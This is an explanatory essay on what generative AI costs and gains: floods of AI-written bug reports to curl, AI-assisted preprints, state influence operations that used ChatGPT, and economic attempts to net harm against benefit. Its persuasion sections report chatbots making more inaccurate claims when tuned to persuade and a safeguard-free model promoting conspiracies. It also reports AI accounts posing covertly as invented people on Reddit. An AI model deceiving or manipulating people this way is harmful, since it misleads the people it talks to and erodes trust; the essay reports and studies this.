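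In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne without offering a bounty. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were then arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all involved AI, and 15% to 16% identified a real security flaw. By October, Stenberg was writing that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement, since the same people could have kept sending false reports for free.

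Better reports created more work for curl. In mid-2025 it received about two a week, which would take seven hours to check at 3.5 hours each. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, or about 25 hours of checking a week. Checking time per real flaw was far lower than in 2025, but total checking time had more than tripled. A real flaw also needs a fix and a published explanation, while a false report needs only a reply. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, was working more than ever, and his wife told him she was worried.

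The project then announced a "curl summer of bliss" (Stenberg, 2026) and refused all security reports during July. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) called the break possibly their best project decision in a long while. Paying customers still got help during the break, but no new company signed up for paid support. Stenberg infers that commercial users weren't worried. Some may not have noticed the break, since curl is often built into other products.

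Reports kept coming after the break. In October curl released a version that fixed 22 security flaws, including its first high-severity flaw since 2023. Luna Tong at Anthropic had found that flaw with the company's scanner for open-source software. In rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026, almost as many as in the nearly seven years it paid people for finding them.

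### What the extra fixes are worth

Most of these 81 flaws were probably not dangerous. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, often through combinations of options that nobody would choose. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed security flaws. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided three were not bugs. The fix proposed for the remaining one would have created the flaw the scanner reported.

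Publishing a flaw also makes work for security teams around the world, who have to check whether it affects them and install the new version. Stenberg says in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that curl's developers don't see or feel this work. If 10,000 organisations each spend half an hour on one flaw, they spend 5,000 hours in total, far more than curl's own team spends on it. Almost all of that time is wasted if the flaw could never have hurt anyone.

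The value of a fix also depends on what attackers would have done without generative AI. Criminals can run the same AI tools, so a flaw that might have stayed hidden for another decade may now be dangerous within months. Fixing it is then essential, but only protects users from a danger that AI created. The gain from generative AI therefore comes from fixing flaws that attackers would have found anyway.

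When Stenberg asked on social media in April 2026, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, and people with a problem are more likely to answer. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts about low-quality AI content from 15 online discussions among developers. The posters described an extra burden on reviewers, a loss of trust and damage to the code. They had chosen to join discussions of the problem, so their posts can't show how common it is.

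### Papers by scientists who use AI

In science, the best evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The study covers about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dating from January 2018 to June 2024.

To identify authors who used AI, the researchers trained a detector on AI-generated text and on abstracts from before 2023, presumably written by people. They assumed that an author adopted AI at the first flagged abstract, then compared the author's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who were never flagged. Detectors have a bad reputation mostly because of judgements about individuals, such as whether a student wrote an essay, according to a blog post also titled *Scientific production in the era of large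 language models* (2026). Errors matter less in an average over many thousands of authors.

Researchers who adopted AI posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background, according to the preprint version of *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026). The gains were largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%. This makes sense if AI mainly saves time on writing, which takes longer in a second language. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a matching pattern in 21.36 million abstracts. In 2024, vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler, and the change was greatest among authors working in non-English-speaking countries.

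The increase may be somewhat overstated. The detector can flag an author only when she posts a paper, so the recorded start of AI use always falls in a productive period, and prolific authors have more chances to be flagged by mistake. People may also start using AI because they have several papers to write. But some authors in the comparison group must have used AI without being flagged, which would make the measured increase too small.

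More papers are a benefit only if they contain something worth knowing. Papers in more complex language were more likely to end up in a journal or at a conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, much as employers on Freelancer.com stopped learning much from tailored proposals. Losing that sign isn't entirely bad, because it was always unfair to good scientists who wrote poor English.

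Adopters also cited a wider range of work, including more books and newer, less-cited papers. This could mean AI helps people find research they would have missed. However, the study counted only citations the researchers could confirm were real, co-author Mathijs De Vaan told CEP, a chemical engineering magazine, in *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). His team is studying invented citations separately.

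Reviewers do much of the extra work that additional papers create. If three reviewers spend four hours each on a paper, an author who submits one more paper a year takes up 12 hours of other scientists' time. If two journals reject it after review before a third accepts it, the total is 36 hours. Authors can make up for this by reviewing three more papers for every extra journal submission, but nobody requires them to.

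### Ways to reduce the flood

The simplest remedy is to charge for submissions. Suppose a project takes a $20 deposit, returns it if the report is valid, and pays a $1,150 reward on top. Sending a report is then worthwhile only if:

*Chance of being valid > deposit / (deposit + reward) = 20 / 1,170 = 1.7%*

A refundable deposit would stop most people who paste in whatever a chatbot tells them, and would hardly affect a professional who is right half the time. It would also exclude a teenager without a bank card, or someone for whom $20 is a week's food. Stenberg has rejected the idea because it would exclude such people and because handling international payments and refunds would be more work. A deposit also fails if valid reports earn no reward, because even a reporter who is 90% sure of being right can only lose money.

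IJCAI, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper for 2026 but waives it if none of the paper's authors has submitted another. An independent researcher with one paper pays nothing, but a student with one paper has to pay if her supervisor is a co-author and is also named on another submission.

Identity checks work badly when anyone can create a new identity for free. Stenberg said in a talk reported by LWN, a news site for Linux developers, that curl banned people who sent AI-written reports, but a banned user can open a new account the next day. Curl also asked people sending reports to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it.

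A stricter check is to ask an established author to vouch for the newcomer. Since January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough for a first-time author to submit to arXiv, and they generally need an endorsement from an established author. This keeps out many fake or careless submissions, but it also keeps out capable scientists who don't know anyone in the field.

Limits on the number or type of submissions don't require anyone to judge quality. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. AI can write a passable survey of a field quickly, so the rule targets the papers that take the least effort to produce. It also delays good surveys by months. A cap on reports per person would have blocked Rogers, whose long lists were among the most useful that curl received.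 Curl's July break was the most extreme limit, since it shut out everyone.

AI can also do the first round of checking. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of false reports and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones. Of the 100 reports in the opening example, about 14 reach the expert, and 4.5 of those are valid on average. The expert then spends about three hours per valid report instead of 20, but misses one valid report in ten. De Vaan hopes that AI can similarly help to pick out the more rigorous papers. However, it could reject work that is good but unusual, and authors could learn to write for the filter. AI also isn't yet reliable at judging severity, as the 40 flaws that Anthropic's scanner overrated show.

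The most promising remedy for software is to require evidence that is quick to check. A proposed change to curl's code must first pass about 200 automated tests, so nobody has to review changes that don't work. For security reports, Stenberg asks for a short program that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but AI can now do it with a prompt or two, so the rule adds little work for honest reporters. It would exclude people who notice a real danger but can't demonstrate it. Most scientific papers have no similarly quick check, because the only way to test a year-long experiment is often to spend another year repeating it.

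## Covert influence operations and political persuasion

Curl's volunteers felt obliged to check each security report in case it was real. Nobody has to read propaganda. An influence operation, meaning a covert campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, has to write its messages, get people to see them and then change those people's minds:

*People persuaded = messages × readers per message × chance that a message persuades a reader*

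Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts, 50 real people see each one, and one view in 10,000 changes a mind. It persuades five people. If AI lets it publish ten times as many posts, it persuades 50, or fewer if the posts compete for the same readers. Reach and persuasion each need separate evidence, but commentators often infer that AI propaganda reaches more people because there is more of it, or that it works because it reaches people.

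### How much more propaganda AI produces

The best measurement of output comes from a study of DC Weekly, a fake American news site belonging to a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles published on the site between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles from a few partisan outlets and changed little more than the outlet's name. Then the wording became original, and one article that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes that the operators forgot to delete described the slant they had requested, such as a cynical tone about NATO. Some included AI-generated scores for the importance of news stories, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

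After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would give a larger increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, because AI could add the desired slant to stories from mainstream outlets. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This is only one site, and its operators may have changed other things at the same time, but the case is good evidence that AI can raise output without making the articles less convincing.

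The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. The stories that spread were about a dozen carefully fabricated ones, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The extra articles may have made the site slightly more convincing, but its operators could have kept copying real articles instead.

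In an older experiment, run in December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*) showed 8,221 Americans short articles from real Russian and Iranian campaigns, or articles on the same subjects by GPT-3. Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Agreement reached 52.7% when a fluent English speaker improved GPT-3's instructions and the researchers used only the most persuasive of three AI articles on each subject.

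These effects are large partly because the researchers showed people the articles and asked their opinion immediately afterwards. Many respondents had probably never thought about some of the claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Compared with the human propaganda it would replace, the AI propaganda ranged from 3.9 points worse to 5.3 points better. GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so AI propaganda may now compare more favourably.

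### How far the operations spread

Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to rate how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI applies the scale in its reports on operations that used ChatGPT.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Operations OpenAI put there in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own audience | "Tech and Tariffs" (China) |
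| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | "Data Center Bandwagon" (China); social media comments by "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to real audiences | International Burke Institute (Russia, low end); "Fish Food" (Russia, top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" (several countries, low end); "No Bell" (Russia, low end); articles by "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) |
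| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" (Russia) |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

The ratings have risen. None of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Operations may be getting better at spreading their material, or OpenAI may be getting better at catching the successful ones.

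### A fake think tank and seven invented journalists

The two highest-profile cases appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. In one, "Dark Clark", Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They seem to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees did much of the research and apparently did not know they worked for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

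The rating of 5 comes from a different part of the operation, which NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. (A school event is arguably a concrete action too, so choosing between 5 and 6 takes some judgement.)

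Other fakes could have done more direct harm. The operators faked a recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In May 2026, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, they also released an audio clip in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the government issued a denial. The denial suggests that officials were worried about the rumour, but it doesn't show how many people believed the clip or what they did as a result.

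AI seems to have contributed little to the success of "Dark Clark". The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they mostly used it to write reports to their bosses. Writing an email to a school doesn't require AI. OpenAI concluded that both operations looked much like complex ones from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One fake journalist posted in the community section of the American news site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review, but editors accepted other pieces. Darren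 Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write something legitimate outlets would publish.

Johnson reports that the operation's published articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media, although one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operation also posted batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) lists a rating of 2 for the comments and 4 for the articles.

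OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and concludes that operations that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition, because any operation that gets into mainstream media scores at least 4 for reach. "No Bell" scored 4 for placing articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI found 53 articles online under his name but didn't estimate how many people had read them.

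### Fake accounts that few people saw

Operations that rely on their own accounts first have to build an audience. In the Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food", an operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different accounts on X posted six of them. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views and came from an account with 827. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI concluded that the accounts' popularity had probably mattered more than the use of AI.

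The six tweets show that AI-written text doesn't automatically attract an audience. They can't show whether human-written tweets would have done better, because the sample is tiny and AI wrote all of them.

Two Chinese campaigns had even less success, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In "Data Center Bandwagon", people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company posed as ordinary Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories, so readers may have been misled mainly about who was posting. In "Tech and Tariffs", the operators generated comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy, and told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI's report rates "Tech and Tariffs" 1, and CyberScoop's coverage implies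 that "Data Center Bandwagon" was rated 2.

A Russian influence operation ran a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). One woman listed as an author did not know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Few people saw those posts, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

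Some operations can do harm without reaching a large audience. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations". Those reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, whose work included harassing individual critics of the government. The operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. They also claimed to have provoked another critic into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints against his replies. By November 2025, X had restricted his account. The Breakout Scale isn't designed to measure this kind of harm, since the aim is to frighten or silence one person.

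### What one company can see

In all these cases, a company reported what it caught on its own product. These reports leave out operators who use other companies' models or run a free model on their own computers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that Iranian state propagandists have also used Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI wouldn't have learned that the campaign had gone ahead if the user hadn't come back.

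Careless operators are therefore probably over-represented among the cases OpenAI publishes. Linvill makes a similar point about "Dark Clark", whose staff were caught partly because they used AI to avoid writing reports themselves. A more careful operation could have spread further without OpenAI noticing. But OpenAI may choose to publish its most striking cases, which would make the average operation look more successful than it is.

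The operators' own reports aren't reliable either, because operators want to impress their bosses. The "Dark Clark" team took credit for events that it had nothing to do with. The anti-Takaichi campaign was less impressive than it sounded. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the operators admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

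CyberScoop points out that OpenAI wants to build data centres in America, so it isn't neutral about a campaign against them. Independent researchers should use a larger sample to test OpenAI's conclusion about the popularity of accounts.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

None of these reports measures whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers have tested this directly by having AI argue with people. The largest such study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models, covering 707 issues and 19 models in total. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

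The most persuasive setup moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often worry about most, added less than one point.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

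Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the measured effect of campaign advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about two points. In similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

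The effect was probably smaller in the United States because most Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates. If so, chatbots would likely have more influence on obscure issues and local elections.

Persuading someone isn't harmful in itself. A voter who changes her mind after hearing accurate arguments may be better informed, and a candidate who openly offers a chatbot to answer questions isn't running an influence operation. But the accuracy results suggest that people who care only about winning would choose settings that produce more false claims.

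### Why a conversation differs from a post

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, while someone scrolling past a post might give it a second. In the British study, the conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Participants had to read that message too, so the back-and-forth conversation explains only part of the gap between the experiment and ordinary life, and attention probably explains most of the rest.

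Suppose one conversation in 40 changes a vote. Changing 10,000 votes would then take 400,000 conversations, or 60,000 hours of voters' time at nine minutes each. AI can supply its side of those conversations cheaply, but it can't make strangers talk to a fake account for nine minutes. The experiments also measured opinion before rivals had a chance to reply. In an election, both sides can use chatbots, and some of their effects may cancel out.

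This limitation doesn't apply to the companies that make popular chatbots, because people already ask those chatbots questions. If one of these companies slanted its chatbot's answers before an election, or a government forced it to, the slanted answers could reach more people in a day than any network of fake accounts. None of the operations OpenAI caught did anything like this, but the results on long conversations are more relevant to this danger than to covert posts on X.

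### Chatbots that reduce conspiracy beliefs

AI's ability to persuade can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 99.2% true and the rest misleading.

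The result is impressive because many psychologists had thought such beliefs were almost impossible to change with evidence. A chatbot can answer the particular evidence a believer cites, which a general leaflet can't. But a fall of 20% still leaves most participants believing the theory to some extent.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and other researchers (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. The standard version gave similar results. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. Whether these conversations help or harm therefore depends heavily on what the developer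 or user tells the model to do.

Reaching people is a problem for good uses too. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked may never ask a chatbot to talk them out of it. But people do ask chatbots whether rumours are true, and those answers reach them without anyone having to build an audience. If one user in a thousand drops a false belief each year as a result, the benefit could outweigh the harm from many posts with 57 views. Nobody has measured how often this happens, or how often a chatbot confirms a false belief instead.

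### Whether the supply of text is what limits propaganda

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that cheaper text changes little, because propagandists were never short of it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), they examined cases from a database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and found that it would usually have been low. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, which found about seven times as much misleading content made without AI as with it.

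They also argue that more fakes would mostly compete for the same willing audience, because people tend to look for and share claims that fit what they already believe. A crude fake is often enough for someone who wants it to be true.

OpenAI's cases give this argument some support. The "Fish Food" operator drafted plans for campaigns in Africa, one with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. If a writer earns $15 an hour and produces ten posts an hour, that budget would pay for up to 400,000 posts a year without any AI. The plans also included local agents and large public events, which ChatGPT can't replace. According to LAist, Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI doesn't solve a propagandist's main problem, which is getting content in front of people in a credible way.

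The evidence from the 2024 elections has limits. The database contains only cases that someone noticed, and a fake video is much easier to notice than a thousand chatbot comments. The evidence also predates AI agents that could run accounts for weeks with little supervision.

These agents are the main reason to think the argument may stop holding. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of AI personas, each with a memory and a consistent identity. They could join online communities, make friends, learn which messages work and create the impression that many independent people agree. An operation would then no longer need to buy popular accounts, because its personas could build their own audience. Most people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so an apparent consensus could be more persuasive than any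 single argument.

The article is mainly a forecast. The closest thing to a field test is an experiment that researchers at the University of Zurich ran on a Reddit forum, r/changemyview, in 2024 and 2025 without telling its users. AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft that these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators objected strongly.

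The result shows that AI personas can take part in a real community unnoticed and persuade people there. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, and they award a mark to anyone who changes their mind. On most of the internet, strangers who argue with people get ignored or blocked. The forum also supplied readers for every comment, so the accounts didn't need to recruit followers.

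Generative AI may also help influence operations recover from exposure. Wack and colleagues note that after the BBC exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several similar sites under other names. A site that AI can fill with articles in a day is easy to replace, so exposing it does less damage to the operation. Platforms can still remove accounts, and an old account with a large following is much harder to replace than a website.

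So far, the difficulty of distributing propaganda seems to limit it more than the difficulty of writing it. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strong for isolated posts and websites, but weaker for AI that can spend months winning people's trust. It would help to know how many accounts in ordinary online communities are already run by AI, but platforms publish little that would let outsiders check.

### Loss of trust

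Propaganda could also do harm by making people doubt everything, even if it persuades no one of a particular claim. If AI makes recordings easy to fake, a real one becomes weaker evidence, much as a tailored proposal did on Freelancer.com. After the hoax about La Paz's water supply, some residents might ignore a genuine warning.

A politician caught on tape can benefit from this doubt by calling the tape a fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support among people who had only read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen a video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video evidence may have since become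 easier to dismiss.

Trust in the news was falling in many countries long before ChatGPT, so low trust in surveys doesn't show how much of the problem AI has caused. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that isolates one part of the effect. The newspaper showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including trust in the newspaper itself, fell by about 0.1 standard deviations.

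Yet the same readers visited its website 2.5% more often afterwards, and five months later they were 1.1% more likely to still be subscribers. People seem to value reliable reporting more when they can't judge for themselves what is real. This is good for established newspapers, but it means that part of what readers spend on them goes towards protecting themselves from fakes. This protection is also available only to people who already have a source they trust. The experiment covered readers of one respected newspaper, and someone who trusts no newspaper may instead give up on the news altogether.

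## Published attempts to subtract the harm from the benefit

Most research on generative AI measures either a benefit or a harm. Only a few works put both into one calculation, and none of them measures the damage from cheating, spam or influence operations. They mainly show how individuals can freely choose a technology and still end up collectively worse off.

### Output that lowers welfare

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) is best known for its low forecast of productivity growth. A shorter part covers "new bad tasks", which earn revenue but leave people worse off. Acemoglu's examples include deepfakes, misleading digital advertisements, addictive social media and AI-powered attacks on computers.

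National accounts have no way to subtract this kind of harm. If AI-written scams lead households to buy $1 billion of extra security software, the software counts as output, although the households are at best as safe as before. Acemoglu therefore separates the two effects of a new task:

*Change in welfare = change in output − change in harm to others*

Acemoglu bases his estimate on two averages from experiments on TikTok and Instagram. A typical user would want $53 a month to quit the platform on their own, but would pay $19 a month for everyone in their social network, themselves included, to quit. Acemoglu assumes that a company could turn the whole $53 into revenue. Each $53 of output then comes with a net loss of $19, or $0.36 per dollar. This implies $72 of harm, since $53 minus $72 is a loss of $19.

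He then needs to know how large the bad tasks might become, and uses the size of some existing industries:

| Item | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X | $460 billion | 1.64% |
| Spending on computer security | $78 billion | 0.28% |
| Spending by attackers, assumed to be a third of that | $26 billion | 0.09% |
| Total | $564 billion | 2.0% |

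Multiplying 2% by 0.36 gives a loss of 0.72%. AI could therefore appear to raise output by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of it, or roughly $200 billion a year. (One passage in the paper prints 0.072%, which is a slip.)

Acemoglu calls this attempt "very speculative", and the size of the bad tasks is the most speculative part. The 2% is the current size of industries that include Facebook, Google Search and antivirus software, all of which existed before ChatGPT. The result therefore estimates what would happen if AI created a second set of industries as large and as harmful, not what AI has done.

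Smaller choices also change the estimate a good deal. Alphabet accounts for $307 billion of the revenue, which is its worldwide total and comes largely from search advertising. Acemoglu accepts that much of this may not be manipulative. Leaving Alphabet out cuts the estimated loss from 0.72% to about 0.33%. But if a platform earned $20 a month from each user instead of $53, the same $19 loss would be $0.95 per dollar of revenue, and the total would rise to 1.9%.

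Acemoglu doesn't subtract this 0.72% loss from his forecast of AI's benefits, but readers can. If people's welfare rises only as much as productivity, by 0.53% to 0.66% over ten years, the result is a net loss of 0.1% to 0.2%. If it rises as much as consumption does in his model, by 0.93% to 1.16%, the result is a net gain of 0.2% to 0.4%. The paper contains support for both assumptions. Either way, the total is close to zero, even with a very large allowance for bad tasks.

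That total leaves out new tasks that do good. A post on the forum LessWrong, *contra acemoglu on ai*, objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect bad new tasks to outweigh good ones. This seems a valid criticism of reading the 0.72% as a forecast. He also left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years, but about two years later AI was proving major mathematical conjectures.

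### Why people use something they wish didn't exist

Acemoglu took the two averages from an earlier version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to stop using TikTok or Instagram for a month while everyone else carried on, and how much they would want if other students stopped as well. The experiments were incentivised, so the answers could affect what participants received.

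In the version that Acemoglu used, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave alone but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. These answers are consistent if the platform harms people who aren't on it. Suppose a student's position is worth $0 when nobody uses the platform:

| Who uses the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
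| Everyone except the student | −$87 | −$57 |

When everyone else is on TikTok, a student who stays off it misses the jokes and the invitations, and is $87 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist. Joining recovers $59 of that, which still leaves her $28 worse off. A survey that measured only how much she would need to be paid to leave would record a $59 benefit and miss the $28 loss. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because quitting alone would make her even worse off.

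Users disagreed widely around these averages. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users felt worse off because the platform exists. For Instagram that is less than half, so the negative average depends on some users disliking it strongly. The newsletter also gives lower figures from a 2024 version of the study, in which users would pay $24 to remove TikTok and $6 to remove Instagram. Using those figures in Acemoglu's calculation, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the loss from 0.72% to 0.57%.

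The Stanford survey of generative AI users asked only the first kind of question. If the ratio for these two social media platforms also held for chatbots, the $172 billion benefit would become a loss of about $62 billion. There is no good reason to think it does hold, but the calculation shows how much the second question matters.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) asks whether anyone uses the image generator Midjourney only because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. Most people who make pictures with it seem to be having fun. Many practical uses also help people regardless of whether others use the tool. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease gets the same help whether or not her neighbours use one, and she loses nothing if they do.

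The comparison with social media works better when people compete, as job applicants do. So the answer probably varies by use, with little or no trap when people ask private questions and possibly a strong one when they write cover letters. A single ratio for all of generative AI would be wrong for both uses.

The ratio also excludes harms that don't come from being left out, such as those from spam. Many people who receive spam would receive just as much if they used AI themselves. Losses from spam would have to be measured separately and subtracted.

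### The closest test for generative AI

No published study seems to have asked AI users how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, for everyone to lose access to AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its two main experiments covered 1,992 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18.

The researchers asked each parent for the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, which normally costs $60, for their child's education. A computer then drew a random sum. Parents whose answer was higher than that sum got the subscription, and the others got the money. Parents did best by answering honestly, because exaggerating could get them the subscription when they would have preferred the cash, and understating could lose them a subscription they wanted more than the cash.

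Parents said how much they would pay in each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points, so parents would pay about $11 more at 80% than at 20%, an increase of over 60%. More than a third of what they would pay at 80% therefore depended on so many other teenagers using AI.

Some parents also read about the Turkish trial in which open access to GPT-4 lowered scores on an unaided exam. They became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on quantitative skills, but they would still pay about as much for the subscription as before. However, 57% of them said they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had read only about benefits.

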